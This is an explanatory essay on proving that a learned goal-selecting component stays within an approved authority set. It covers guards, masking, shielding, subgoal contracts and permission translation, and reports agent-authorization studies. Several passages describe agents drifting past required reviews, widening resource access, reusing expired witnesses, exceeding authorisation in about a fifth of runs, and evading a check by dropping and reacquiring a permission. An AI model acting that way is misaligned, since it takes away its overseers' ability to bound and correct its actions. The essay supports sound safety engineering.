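# Proving and testing that a learning component can never add a goal

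## What "never adding a goal" means, with a small example

Many autonomous systems contain a component trained on data or by trial and error. In some of them, that component also chooses the system's next goal. For example, a trained network might choose a robot's next errand, or a language model might set its own next task. Nobody can tell from a large network's parameters what it will choose in a new situation, and further training may change its choices. An engineer who wants a firm limit therefore has reason to put it outside the trained component. A person lists the approved goals, and ordinary fixed code passes only those goals to the part of the system that acts.

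The statement that a design's learning component can never add a goal covers several different claims. An engineer can prove some of them from the design, but not the strongest one, which is probably what many people take the statement to mean.

### A hospital robot with five goals

The learning component, or learner, is the part of a system whose behaviour comes from training or experience and may keep changing. A state is the description of the situation that the system uses to make a choice. A policy is the rule for making a choice in a given state, and a deterministic policy always makes the same choice in the same state. A goal here is an explicit objective that the rest of the system will act on once the learner selects it.

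For example, a robot on a hospital ward might have a state that records its battery level (low, medium or high), its mode (normal or maintenance) and whether a person is in the room. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible states. Its goal catalogue, the finite list of goals that the system can represent and carry out, contains *wait*, *ask* (put a question to a member of staff), *recharge*, *deliver* and *disinfect*. A trained network takes in the state and picks one of these five goals.

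The goals that the hospital allows depend on the state. It always authorises *wait*, *ask* and *recharge*. It authorises *deliver* only in normal mode, and *disinfect* only in normal mode when the room is empty. The authority set A(s) contains the goals that the learner may select in state s.

| Situation | States | Goals in A(s) | Authorised pairs | Unauthorised pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal mode, room empty | 3 | all five | 15 | 0 |
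| Normal mode, person in room | 3 | all but *disinfect* | 12 | 3 |
| Maintenance mode, room empty or not | 6 | *wait*, *ask*, *recharge* | 18 | 12 |
| Total | 12 | | 45 | 15 |

The hospital therefore authorises 45 of the 60 possible pairs of a state and a goal. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) makes a similar distinction in access control for AI agents. It treats the vocabulary of possible actions as part of a domain's schema, and the authority granted over that vocabulary as a decision made for a particular deployment. A second hospital could buy the same robot with the same five goals and draw up a different table.

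A deterministic policy for this robot assigns one of five goals to each of twelve states, so there are 5^12 = 244,140,625 such policies. A policy complies in every state if each goal it assigns is authorised in that state. Five goals are authorised in each of the three normal states with an empty room, four in each of the three normal states with a person present, and three in each of the six maintenance states. That gives 5^3 × 4^3 × 3^6 = 5,832,000 compliant policies, or 2.4% of the total. Restricting the robot to the catalogue of five goals therefore does little by itself to ensure compliance, since nearly 98% of the policies that choose only from the catalogue break the hospital's rules in at least one state. This percentage doesn't estimate how often training goes wrong, because training does not select policies uniformly at random.

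A compliant policy isn't necessarily a good one. One of the 5,832,000 compliant policies waits in all twelve states. Another sets off on deliveries with a low battery, which the hospital's table permits because its entries don't depend on the battery level.

The guard is fixed, non-learned code that checks each of the learner's proposals before it reaches the rest of the system. If the proposal is in A(s), the guard passes it on. If not, the guard substitutes a fallback, an output that every authority set contains. For this robot the fallback is *wait*. If a badly trained learner proposes *disinfect* in all twelve states, the robot disinfects in the three states where that is allowed and waits in the other nine. The guard does not improve the learner, but it turns each of the 244,140,625 possible policies into one of the 5,832,000 compliant ones, and it leaves policies that already comply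 unchanged.

### Three claims in one phrase

The statement that the robot's learner can never add a goal can be taken to mean that the list of five goals never gets longer. This reading, the catalogue claim, is about a data structure. If the learner cannot write to the memory that holds the list, and the network's output is a choice among the five positions, then no output means "patrol the corridor". Someone can verify this by reading the code, without knowing anything about the training. But the catalogue claim leaves a lot open, since it would still hold if the robot started disinfecting a room with a patient in it.

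The hospital presumably wants containment, which means that every selected goal lies in A(s), whatever the state and whatever the learner has learned. The learner may propose any goal, but "selected" refers only to what the guard outputs. One can prove containment from the design because the guard is fixed code. Containment does not depend entirely on the catalogue claim. If the manufacturer added a sixth goal to the catalogue, containment would still hold as long as no authority set included that goal.

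The phrase can also mean that the robot's behaviour never serves a purpose that is missing from the list. Suppose training has left the learner with a habit of selecting *ask* whenever somebody is in the room. People stay to answer, and while they stay, the hospital's rules forbid *disinfect*, so the room goes uncleaned for days. Every selection was authorised, and the catalogue still has five entries. The robot might be avoiding disinfection or keeping people in the room, or *ask* may just have earned a little more reward in training. We can't find out which by reading the code, because no variable holds the value "avoid disinfecting".

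This claim about ends differs from the other two because an observer has to infer the end from a run of behaviour, and more than one end may fit. Goal recognition, the research field that attempts such inferences, starts from a set of hypotheses about the goal, as Meneguzzi and Pereira explain in *A Survey on Goal Recognition as Planning*, so an end that nobody thought of is not among the candidates. There may also be no goal to find. *Software Agents with Concerns of their Own* (2015) discusses programs that only follow rules but whose behaviour can be explained as if they had goals. Containment rules out only those ways of serving an unlisted end that need an unauthorised selection.

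### Agents with fixed goals and agents that form new ones

The hospital robot follows an old type of design. The chapter *Goal-dependent Learning* describes another example, a simulated infant that learns how its eye and hand move. Each goal has a list of things the infant may attend to and a list of actions it may take. A fixed table determines how the infant moves from one goal to the next. The programmer writes all the goals beforehand, and the infant cannot invent another.

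For 10% of the time, the program lifts the restriction on actions and lets the agent take any action. This is sensible because an agent that never moved its hand while studying its eye would learn that the hand always stays where it is. The catalogue claim holds for this agent without exception, but someone told only that "the goals are fixed" would not know that its actions are sometimes unrestricted.

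Goal-reasoning agents, by contrast, are designed to add goals. *Goal Reasoning* (Aha, 2018) describes them as agents that deliberate on and select their own objectives. In goal-driven autonomy, a simple form of goal reasoning, the agent compares what happened with what it expected from its plan. When the two differ, it explains the difference, formulates a goal in response, then chooses which of its pending goals to pass to the planner. The appeal is clearest when the operator is out of reach, as with underwater vehicles that may lose contact for weeks.

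Aha also says that goal reasoning stops when a designer supplies a complete function from every state the agent can encounter to the goal it should pursue, because the agent then only has to retrieve goals. The hospital robot's policy is such a function, with twelve entries, except that training filled them in. By this criterion, the robot still retrieves goals and does not form them.

Aha is interested in environments too complex for anyone to write the complete function. This is less of a problem for an authority set than for a policy, because A(s) only has to list the permitted goals for a state, not identify the best one. A designer can cover every unforeseen state with a single rule that permits only *wait*. This is an easy way to make A(s) complete, but it depends on the assumption that waiting does no harm.

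Some agents fall in between. Choi's *Nomination and Prioritization of Goals in a Cognitive Architecture* extends ICARUS, a software framework for modelling human cognition, so that top-level goals come and go while the agent runs. The programmer stores general goals together with the conditions that make them relevant. In a driving example, one of these amounts to "be stopped, and clear of this pedestrian", and the system creates a copy of it for each pedestrian ahead of the car. Three jaywalkers therefore produce three new goals. The agent has added goals if we count copies but not if we count the programmer's templates, so a catalogue must specify which it lists. The hospital robot's *deliver* raises the same issue, since every delivery has a destination. It counts as one goal here, assuming that the hospital's ordering system, and not the learner, supplies the address.

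Subgoals make it even harder to say what counts as adding a goal. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) gives the example of a warehouse robot that finds its battery critically low and generates the subgoal of going to a charging station. The hospital robot achieves the same thing by selecting *recharge*, which was already on its list. An agent whose subgoals nobody can list beforehand has to give up the catalogue claim, but it can keep a form of containment in which new goals bring no new authority. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme in which a goal that one agent hands to another must be a narrowed version of its parent. When the agent replans, the system checks the new plan against what the parent goal still allows after the steps already taken. The new plan can therefore change the method, but it cannot restore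 resources already used or cancel an obligation.

It also matters how broad the goals on the list are. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes an agent's mission from its goals and allows designers to add or change goals while the mission stays the same. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) notes that language-model agents that devise their own tasks are still always constrained by the implementation or the system prompt, even if the prompt is only to maximise long-term creative impact. That is true, but a constraint that broad excludes almost nothing, so an agent could always keep to a single approved objective and still do nearly anything.

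### Containment written out

For the hospital robot, with S for the set of twelve states and π for a learner's policy, containment reads:

> For every state s in S and every policy π: guard(s, π(s)) ∈ A(s).

The first "every" includes rare states, such as a low battery, maintenance mode and a person in the room all at once. The second includes the robot's current policy, the one it will have after the next training run, and one that an attacker has trained to misbehave. The proof can ignore all differences between them because both branches of the guard return a member of A(s). *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) likewise requires behaviour to stay within the permitted set at every step, "not usually, but always". It adds that this is a requirement on the design and that a realised system may fall short of it. A robot would fall short, for example, if its motors also accepted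 commands that bypassed the guard.

*Governed Individuation* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) observes that whatever a gate admits lies within the gate's own allow-set by definition. Suppose the robot's learner could add *disinfect* to A(s) for the maintenance states. The guard would then pass *disinfect* in maintenance mode, and containment would still hold because the output would lie in A(s). The statement has content only if A(s) means the hospital's table of 45 authorised pairs and the learner cannot edit it.

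Compare all this with the report that no violation turned up in testing. Written out in the same style, the report covers much less:

> For the one policy π₀ that the testers ran, and for each state s that came up in their tests: π₀(s) ∈ A(s).

A robot without a guard might have a policy that is wrong in only one state, selecting *disinfect* when the battery is low, the robot is in maintenance mode and a person is in the room. If this state comes up once in 10,000 decisions and testers watch 1,000 independent decisions, the chance that they never see it is 0.9999^1000, or about 90%, so the robot will most likely pass. If it then makes 200 decisions a day on the ward, it will start disinfecting around somebody about once every fifty days.

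On a robot this small, a tester can do far better by checking all twelve states. For a deterministic policy, the result is as good as a proof, provided the tester skips none. If the tester leaves out one maintenance state, two fifths of the policies that pass the other eleven checks still contain a violation, because the hospital forbids two of the five goals in that state. The result also applies only to the policy tested, so the tester has to start again after the next training update. Twelve checks are enough only because the state consists of three simple facts. A robot that chose its goals from raw camera images would have too many states to test.

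## Writing down what the learner is authorised to choose

The containment claim for the hospital robot takes the table of 45 authorised pairs as given, but somebody has to write that table. Writing it is quick with twelve states and five goals, harder for a software agent that edits files and sends messages, and harder still for one that invents its own subgoals.

### Four conditions on an authority set

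An authority set needs an entry for every state the system can get into. Suppose the robot's battery sensor breaks and reports "unknown". The table has rows for only twelve states, and this isn't one of them. The guard then does whatever its programmer chose for missing rows, and a careless programmer may have treated the absence of a refusal as permission. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, describe this fault in Rego, a programming language for access rules. If a Rego policy has no default, a request that matches no rule produces "undefined" instead of "false", and some systems will then grant access. The robot's catch-all rule closes this gap by permitting only *wait* in any state without a row. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MASDRIFT*, use a policy format for groups of AI agents that makes gaps harder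 to create. Each tool has exactly one rule, and a policy author disables a tool by marking its rule "never" instead of deleting it.

The set must also never be empty, because an empty set leaves the guard with no authorised output, not even a fallback. (A learner that may choose only from the permitted options has the same problem.) An empty set can result from combining rules that are reasonable separately. For example, the fire officer might forbid *wait* whenever the robot is standing in a fire exit, while the maintenance department permits only *wait* when a fault light is on. A robot that develops a fault in a fire exit then has no permitted goal. De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, in *Synthesis Foundations for Online LTLf Goal Management*, meet a similar problem in planning and suggest adding an action that changes nothing to every state. This solves the formal problem, but it doesn't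 help in the fire exit, where the fire officer forbids standing still, so the hospital has to decide which rule takes priority.

A set of authorised choices that isn't empty may still be too small for the job. *Permission Denied* (2026) ran coding agents under successively tighter security policies. More runs failed as the policies tightened, and in most of the extra failures the agent used up its budget or finished with a wrong solution.

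The guard must also be able to decide membership before the action happens, using the information it has. It can evaluate "Disinfect only if the door is locked", but not "Disinfect only if nobody will come in during the next ten minutes". Some rules are decidable in principle but too slow to check. For instance, De Giacomo and colleagues' system checks whether an agent can achieve all its goals however the environment behaves, and the time this takes can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the goals. A guard that runs out of time can keep containment by refusing the proposal, but it will then refuse some legitimate proposals.

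Someone other than the learner has to write the set of choices the learner is authorised to make. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) gives a practical reason for this in coding agents. The language model reads its user's request alongside project files that any contributor could have altered. The program around the model therefore treats every tool call as an untrusted request and checks it against permissions stored outside the conversation.

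Letting learners narrow the authorised set, but not widen it, is safe for containment but can prevent the system from doing much of its work. Xu and colleagues tested this on 600 office tasks that agents passed among themselves. In one arrangement, a separate agent wrote a policy from the user's original request, and a monitor checked every tool call against it. In the other, each agent passed the policy on with the work and could only narrow it. The second arrangement stopped every action that the user had reserved, but it also blocked up to 54.5% of the calls that the tasks required, compared with at most 3.5% in the first. This happened because the delegating agents couldn't foresee what later work would need.

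### Names, effects and sequences

The hospital's table authorises actions by name. This is enough if each name always leads to the same kind of effect and the learner doesn't fill in any details. *Deliver* qualifies because the ordering system supplies the address. A coding agent's tool call usually doesn't, because the model chooses the arguments as well as the tool. An agent whose only permitted tool is "run a command" can read a file, delete it or send it to a stranger.

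Even an operation's name and all its arguments may not be enough to determine whether it is authorised. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, built a benchmark that presents the same operation with different evidence of authorisation, so that a good checker must sometimes allow it and sometimes block it. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) does something similar for agents that act for an organisation, where the requester's identity, the applicable policy and the current records determine whether the agent may act. An author can still write A(s) for such cases, provided the state s includes these facts. A list that leaves them out will be wrong for some requesters, whether or not it includes the operation.

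The alternative is to authorise effects, meaning what an action changes or reads. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, score every action from 0 to 1 on each of six dimensions:

- changing the state of the system
- executing code
- reaching outside the environment
- reading sensitive data
- affecting a wide area
- leaving something behind that outlasts the task

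Each task has a limit on every dimension. If the task is to read a bug report and suggest a patch, the agent only needs to read, so any write exceeds the limit, whichever command performs it. Defining authority by effects also leaves the agent free to choose its method. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) recommends defining authority this way for benchmarks, partly because different plans can complete the same task.

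But a guard must determine an action's effect before the action runs. Tu and Tu estimate the effect from the command's text, measure it again after execution from changes to files and other records, and keep the higher score. The late measurement is fine for their purpose, which is training a model, but a guard can't use it to stop an action that has already happened. Authority over effects is therefore enough when fixed code can predict or physically limit each effect, and when each effect is acceptable whatever came before it.

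That last condition often fails. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, by Zhu and Wang, gives a small example. An agent is diagnosing a failed software deployment. It may select an unreviewed artefact (a built version of the software), and it may route production traffic, the requests of real users, to the selected artefact. It may not do both unless it has recorded a review in between. Compare two histories:

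> Safe: select, record review, route.
>
> Drifted: select, route.

Every action in both histories is on the list of permitted actions, and a checker without memory cannot tell the histories apart. Suppose the checker is a function c of the proposed action and a fixed list M. Just before the last step, it receives the same inputs, (route, M), in the safe history and the drifted one, so it must return the same answer in both. If c(route, M) is "allow", the last step sends users to unreviewed code in the drifted history, and if it is "refuse", the checker blocks a properly reviewed deployment in the safe one.

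Choosing a different list doesn't help, because the list would still be the same in both histories. Randomising the decision doesn't help either. A checker that allows *route* with probability q lets the drifted history through with probability q and blocks the safe one with probability 1 − q, so the two error rates always add up to 1. A checker can be safe by always refusing *route*, but the result shows that it can't also let the legitimate work finish.

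Tu and Tu's scores for a whole run can miss drift in a similar way. A run's score on each dimension is the highest score of any single action. The drifted history contains only actions that also occur in the safe one, so if each action scores the same in both, the drifted history cannot score higher. Catching the drift would also require a separate rule about the state.

*AgentCap* (2026) partly supports authority over sequences. Its policies can require certain steps before a write and forbid an agent from holding two hazardous permissions at once. A ban on holding *select* and *route* together would not be enough here, because an agent could select the artefact, give up that permission, obtain *route*, and then route traffic without a review.

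The checker needs some memory. In this example, it is enough to record whether the selected artefact is unreviewed and whether a review of it is on record. If the state includes both facts, A(s) can omit *route* only when the artefact is unreviewed and no review is on record. Containment then has the same form as it had for the robot. But fixed code must keep both facts up to date and clear the record of a review when the agent selects a different artefact.

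### When the learner proposes its own subgoals

Adding two facts to the state works when the designer knows which sequences matter. But an agent that invents subgoals keeps producing new sequences, so the guard needs a test for each proposed goal. De Giacomo and colleagues' system adopts a new goal if the agent can achieve it together with every goal of higher priority, and drops any lower-priority goals that have become impossible. This is a sensible way to check that a set of goals is coherent, but it doesn't check whether the agent is authorised to pursue them. The system could adopt the goal of disinfecting an occupied room, for example, because the agent can achieve it.

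Zhu and Wang instead ask whether the new goal stays within an approved task. Their scheme starts with a root contract, a structured description of the whole task that the agent's principal (the person it acts for) supplies or approves. The contract lists the permitted sequences of effects, the forbidden states, the resources available, the obligations still to meet, and the condition for finishing. The agent's goals form a graph below this root, with each subgoal attached to a parent. Every goal has its own finishing condition and a list of all the sequences it might still produce. The agent may also describe its goals in ordinary language, but these descriptions don't authorise anything.

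To add or replace a subgoal, the agent must submit a witness, a piece of structured evidence that a separate checker can verify. The central condition is

> K_new ⊆ K_parent ∩ t⁻¹L.

Here K_new is the set of sequences that could follow if the checker accepts the change, and K_parent is the set the parent goal still permits. L is the set of sequences the root contract permits, t is what the agent has done so far, and t⁻¹L is the set of continuations the contract still permits after t. In the example, once the agent has selected the unreviewed artefact, t⁻¹L includes "record review, route" but not "route" alone.

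The other conditions each prevent a different kind of cheating. No continuation may reach a forbidden state. The subgoal's resources must fit within those of both its parent and the root, and its obligations must be the parent's obligations minus any that the agent can prove it has met. Finishing the subgoals, together with any remaining work, must satisfy the parent's finishing condition, so that the agent cannot substitute an easier one. The witness must also refer to the current version of the policy, the state and the graph, so old witnesses expire if the policy changes.

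In the drifted history, the agent replaces the original finishing condition with "production responds" and leaves out the review. The checker rejects this replacement before the agent can request the routing step, because both the new condition and the new sequence fall outside the parent goal. When the agent requests an effect, the checker tests it again immediately before execution.

Zhu and Wang prove by induction that the actions taken always stay within L. The initial goal permits only safe continuations. An accepted change to the graph permits no continuation outside the old limits. An executed effect moves one step along a permitted continuation, so what remains is also safe. The proof assumes, among other things, that no effect bypasses the checker, that the checked effect is the one executed, and that the model of the environment covers every outcome the contract depends on.

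The study that accompanies the proof has 96 cases in 48 matched pairs. The members of a pair share a contract, a starting state and the available operations, but in one of them the agent's goals or the order of its actions drift outside the contract. Zhu and Wang compared their scheme with five simpler checks. All six let the 48 legitimate cases finish. The results for the 48 drifted cases were:

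| Check | Stopped in time | Reached a forbidden state |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted actions | 4 | 33 |
| Permitted actions and resources for each goal | 9 | 33 |
| Declared purpose of each step | 9 | 33 |
| Inspection of the final state | 4 | 33 |
| Full history and planned continuation | 37 | 0 |
| Complete scheme | 48 | 0 |

Inspecting the final state detected all 33 forbidden outcomes, but only after they had happened. The history-aware check let 11 drifted cases through, although none of them reached a forbidden state. In five the agent widened its access to resources, in five it relied on an expired witness, and in one it combined subgoals without the required evidence.

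These results are better evidence of which information a check needs than of how well the scheme would work in practice. The history-aware check received no information about resources, expiry or evidence for combining subgoals, so it could hardly have caught those 11 cases. Zhu and Wang built the cases, and the 48 pairs contain only 25 distinct structures. Half of the pairs have tasks modelled on public benchmarks, but the researchers devised the drift in them. The study therefore gives no estimate of how often real agents drift.

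The scheme also works only in finite, structured domains with a single principal. The implementation accepts at most 64 goals, each with up to 256 possible continuations of up to 64 effects. Combining subgoals requires especially heavy computation because the checker must check every order in which their steps could interleave. Two independent subgoals of four steps each can interleave in 8!/(4! × 4!) = 70 ways. Adding a third of the same length raises the number to 12!/(4! × 4! × 4!) = 34,650, which exceeds the program's limit of 4,096, so the program rejects the combination. Within the limits, authorising a change to the goals typically took only 84 microseconds on an Apple M4 Max, rising to about 24 milliseconds for a goal with 256 continuations.

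### Authority compiled from a request

Zhu and Wang leave writing the contract to others. People usually state what they want in ordinary language, so it is tempting to have a language model translate the request into an authority set.

The translations contain many errors. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy gave a language model 372 access rules in English and asked for Rego code. With a single prompt, 15.3% of the resulting policies passed all their checks. A longer procedure, which first broke each rule into its parts and then repaired and tested the code, raised this to 50.3%. The model was particularly weak on prohibitions, getting 62.5% of them wrong with the single prompt and 12.5% with the longer procedure. In a typical failure, it wrote a policy that granted nothing by default but contained no explicit prohibition. Such code compiles, but it doesn't block access that another rule grants.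 In other cases the model turned "the assigned nurse" into any nurse, or dropped a condition such as "for their team".

Xu and colleagues got better results on a narrower problem. Their separate agent only had to decide whether the user's request authorised each tool immediately, after a further approval, or not at all, and to state the tool's permitted scope. Its balanced accuracy on the timing of authorisation was between 97.7% and 99.2%. Those tasks stated explicitly which actions the user wanted to reserve, but according to *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), users of coding agents rarely list what is off-limits. Tu and Tu report that in AuthBench, a benchmark of permissions set before a task begins, leading models both withheld access that the task needed and granted access that it didn't.

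Some of these mistakes may arise because the request itself can reasonably be translated in several ways. *OverAct* (2026) gives the example of a customer who asks a banking agent to "check my balance". The literal words cover one figure, but the customer might also like to see recent transactions, and the bank's own rules may permit something different. Asking for the least authority that will do the job doesn't always settle the question. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. It found more than one minimal set of permissions for 29.8–33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, Microsoft's interface to its online services, and for 3.2% of Google tasks. The alternatives always authorised different operations, and the paper recommends showing them to whoever approves the grant. The system in *Beyond OAuth* (2026) asks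 the user for permission when a request is too vague to authorise an operation, as with "read this file and follow the instructions".

Leaving the agent to judge its own limits is risky. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tested four models on 286 tasks in several configurations and found that the models exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of runs. More reasoning effort didn't consistently help.

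A proof of containment cannot correct a bad translation, because it doesn't refer to what the hospital meant. If the hospital intended the authority set A\* and the file contains A′, the proof establishes that every output in state s lies in A′(s). This guarantees that every possible learner's outputs lie in A\*(s) only if A′(s) is a subset of A\*(s) in every state. If A′(s) contains even one extra goal in one state, and a learner proposes that goal there, the guard will accept it. An omission from A′ is less dangerous in this respect, since it makes the system less useful but doesn't let anything unauthorised through.

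Suppose a translator drops the words "when the room is empty" from the hospital's rule about disinfecting. The table now authorises 48 pairs instead of 45, with one new pair for each of the three battery levels in normal mode with a person present. Of the 5^6 × 3^6 = 11,390,625 policies that comply with the new table, only 5,832,000 (51.2%) comply with the rule the hospital intended. The guard would pass all 11,390,625 unchanged, and the proof of containment would still hold as written.

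Someone has to check by other means that the table matches the intention. On the ward this is easy, because a nurse can read all 60 pairs and notice the three that are wrong. For larger policies, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* suggests checking the recorded effects against independently specified rules. Independence matters because Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy's procedure generates both the policy and its tests, so a misreading at the start could end up in both.

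## Choosing where to enforce the bound

Once the hospital has a table that matches its intention, the engineer has to decide where in the robot's program to apply it. The program can limit what the learner can express, remove forbidden goals before the learner chooses, or check the choice afterwards. Numerical outputs, such as speed, need other methods. The designs differ in what they guarantee and in how well the learner learns.

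### Choosing a position in the catalogue

In the simplest design, the network gives each of the five goals a score, and fixed code looks up the goal at the position with the highest score. This establishes the catalogue claim but not containment. It does not reduce performance as long as the catalogue contains the goals the job needs.

*Selection as Power* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) describes a scheme for choosing which of several AI agents should handle a task. Fixed rules draw up the list of candidates, and training changes how the system scores and filters them. After every update, the program moves the learned parameters back into an allowed set, which the learner cannot alter. This stops any one candidate from taking more than a fixed share of the selections. In tests on financial scenarios, learning without this limit repeatedly ended with one candidate chosen every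 time. But a limit on shares doesn't restrict individual choices, so a robot that selected *disinfect* only 1% of the time could still do it around patients.

### Masking before the choice

In masking, fixed code replaces the score of every option outside the authority set A(s) with a very large negative number. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, and the program draws an option with those probabilities. If the masked options get a probability of exactly zero and at least one option remains unmasked, every choice lies in A(s).

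*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four options that all score 1.0. Without a mask, each has probability 0.25. Masking the third option by replacing its score with −10^8 gives the other three 0.33 each. If the program then draws the first option and earns a reward of 1, training adjusts the network's four scores in the direction (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25) without the mask and (0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33) with it, so the masked option's score gets no adjustment in this state. Huang and Ontañón prove that the second direction is the correct gradient for the masked policy, so masking doesn't bias the learning.

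One experiment compared masking with the common alternative, penalizing the learner for invalid actions. The task was to harvest resources in a small strategy game, on maps from 4 × 4 to 24 × 24 squares. Masked learners averaged 40 points on every map. Penalized learners reached 40 on the smallest map with one of the four penalties tried, and never averaged more than 1 point on the larger maps. A random choice of unit is valid with probability 2/16 on the smallest map but only 2/576 on the largest, so most of these learners rarely found a reward to learn from. The mask covered only some parts of each action, so the experiment is evidence about how masking affects learning, but not about whether it can contain a learner.

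Fines can also do damage in states that the learner hasn't reached yet. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, describe an agent walking down a corridor towards a staircase. The action *descend* is useless at every step of the corridor, so training keeps lowering its score. The same parameters produce the scores at the staircase, so *descend* becomes unlikely there too, before the agent has ever arrived. For a simplified type of network, they prove that after T updates

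> probability of *descend* at the staircase ≤ e^(−K) / n,

where n is the number of actions and K is the suppression accumulated over the T updates. With five actions and K = 5, the bound is about 0.0013, or one try in 740. The hospital robot could have the same trouble with *disinfect*, which is forbidden in nine of its twelve states.

The comparison with the robot isn't exact, however, because Zabounidis and colleagues assume that an invalid action is always worse than some valid one, whereas an unauthorised goal may earn a high reward. If the robot earns its full reward for disinfecting an occupied room, training without a mask or a penalty will make that choice more likely.

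A network trained with a mask gets little training signal about which options are forbidden, so it does badly when the mask is removed. In Huang and Ontañón's game, removing the mask after training cut the average score from 40 points to 33.5 on the smallest map and 17.4 on the largest, where the learner selected an invalid unit about 150 times in a game of at most 200 steps. Zabounidis and colleagues trained a network to predict the mask as well. It scored 43.2 with the predicted mask and 43.9 with the true one. That loss is small for a game, but a predicted mask is unsuitable for containment because it is part of the learner, and one wrong prediction can admit a forbidden goal.

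### Checking the choice afterwards

The guard described earlier provides containment for every learner, but it complicates training. When the guard replaces the learner's proposed *disinfect* with *wait* and a reward follows, the program needs a rule for what the learner should learn about *disinfect*.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways to reward a refused proposal during training. The program can penalize the proposal, which teaches the learner to avoid it, although nothing ensures that the final policy will. Or it can give the proposal the reward for the substitute, in which case the learner may learn to treat *disinfect* as another way of waiting. Under either rule, the guard has to stay on after training.

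Their paper introduced shielding in reinforcement learning. A shield is a guard whose authority set comes from a model of the environment, so it can refuse an action that is harmless now but makes an accident unavoidable later. The construction treats safety as a game: the environment picks the next observation, the system picks an action, and the system loses if it ever breaks the safety rule. An algorithm finds the set W of positions from which the system can always avoid losing, whatever the environment does. The shield permits exactly the actions that lead to a position in W. Every position in W has at least one such action, so the shield never runs out of permitted actions, provided the model covers everything the real environment can do.

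One example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second, the outflow may be zero, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Opening it can therefore add 6 litres before it can close again. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, even though the tank still looks safe at that level.

A shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions before it chooses (*preemptive* shielding), which amounts to a mask, or replace unsafe actions after it chooses (*post-posed* shielding). With post-posed shielding, the learner can submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the first safe one. If the learner can observe the shield's state and the rule for choosing substitutes doesn't change over time, the shield and the environment together behave like an ordinary environment.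 Algorithms known to converge on a good policy therefore still do so with a shield.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on two grid worlds, a simulated car, the submarine game *Seaquest* and the water tank. The times they report for computing a shield are all two seconds or less. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. Shielded learners also found the best policy for the tank sooner, but in *Seaquest* the shield made no difference to the score. In one grid world, only the learner that ranked three actions and received no punishment for actions the shield refused found the best path. The training rule can therefore affect how well a learner performs even when every version is safe. These problems were small, and the game for the water tank had only 602 positions.

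Computing the whole shield in advance can be impractical for larger problems. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield that is computed during play, in a two-player version of the game Snake. While the snake moves along a corridor, the program estimates the risk of a collision for each possible turn at the next crossing. Looking up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second, but the time grows exponentially with the number of steps. This shield gives a weaker guarantee than the water tank's because it looks only a limited number of steps ahead and takes the least risky turn when every turn is too risky.

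With a simple learner and the shield in place during play, the snake won 96 of 100 games, compared with 54 for a learner that never had a shield. Könighofer and colleagues then trained a deep network in four ways and tested each result with and without a shield:

| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield that also fines refused moves | 776 | 919 |
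| Lenient shield that also fines refused moves | 741 | 925 |

The networks trained with a shield did worse than the network trained without one when they all played unshielded. Penalties reduced the gap but didn't close it. An engineer who uses a shield only during training, to stabilise it, may end up with a less safe policy than ordinary training would have produced.

Penalising corrected actions helped here but hurt in the grid world of Alshiekh and colleagues. It also worked best overall in the benchmark in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In that benchmark, training on the substitute action as if the learner had chosen it worsened results when the guard replaced actions outright. The best training rule probably depends on the task, but containment doesn't depend on which rule is used.

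### Clipping and projecting a number

When the learner outputs a speed rather than a choice from a catalogue, the program can clip it to the permitted range. If the hospital permits speeds from 0 to 1 metre per second, anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1. Clipping each number separately guarantees containment when the ranges are independent, but not when the limits interact. For example, if a robot may move at up to 1 metre per second in any direction, the learner could output 1 forwards and 1 sideways. Each number is within its range, but the combined speed is about 1.41 metres per second.

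Projection replaces a forbidden output with the nearest permitted one, here about 0.71 in each direction. But the nearest permitted point lies exactly on the boundary, so an algorithm that finds it only approximately may return a point just outside. *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues, 2026) avoids this for elliptical regions. Its layer starts at the centre and takes a fixed number of steps towards the network's proposal, while a penalty that steepens near the boundary pushes the point away from it. The paper proves that, with suitable step sizes, every intermediate point lies inside the region whatever the network proposes, so an engineer can stop after any number of steps. Taking ten steps instead of one cut the average distance from the exact answer from about 1.4 to 0.1 metres per second squared.

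They tested the layer on a simulated drone that steers through mazes by choosing its acceleration. Before any training, every flight without the layer hit a wall. With the layer no flight did, and none reached its goal either. After training, the numbers of successful flights out of 108 were:

| Training examples | Trained and flown with the layer | Layer added after training | No layer |
|---|---|---|---|
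| 10,000 | 102 | 60 | 90 |
| 20,000 | 90 | 102 | 90 |
| About 83,000 | 96 | 102 | 102 |

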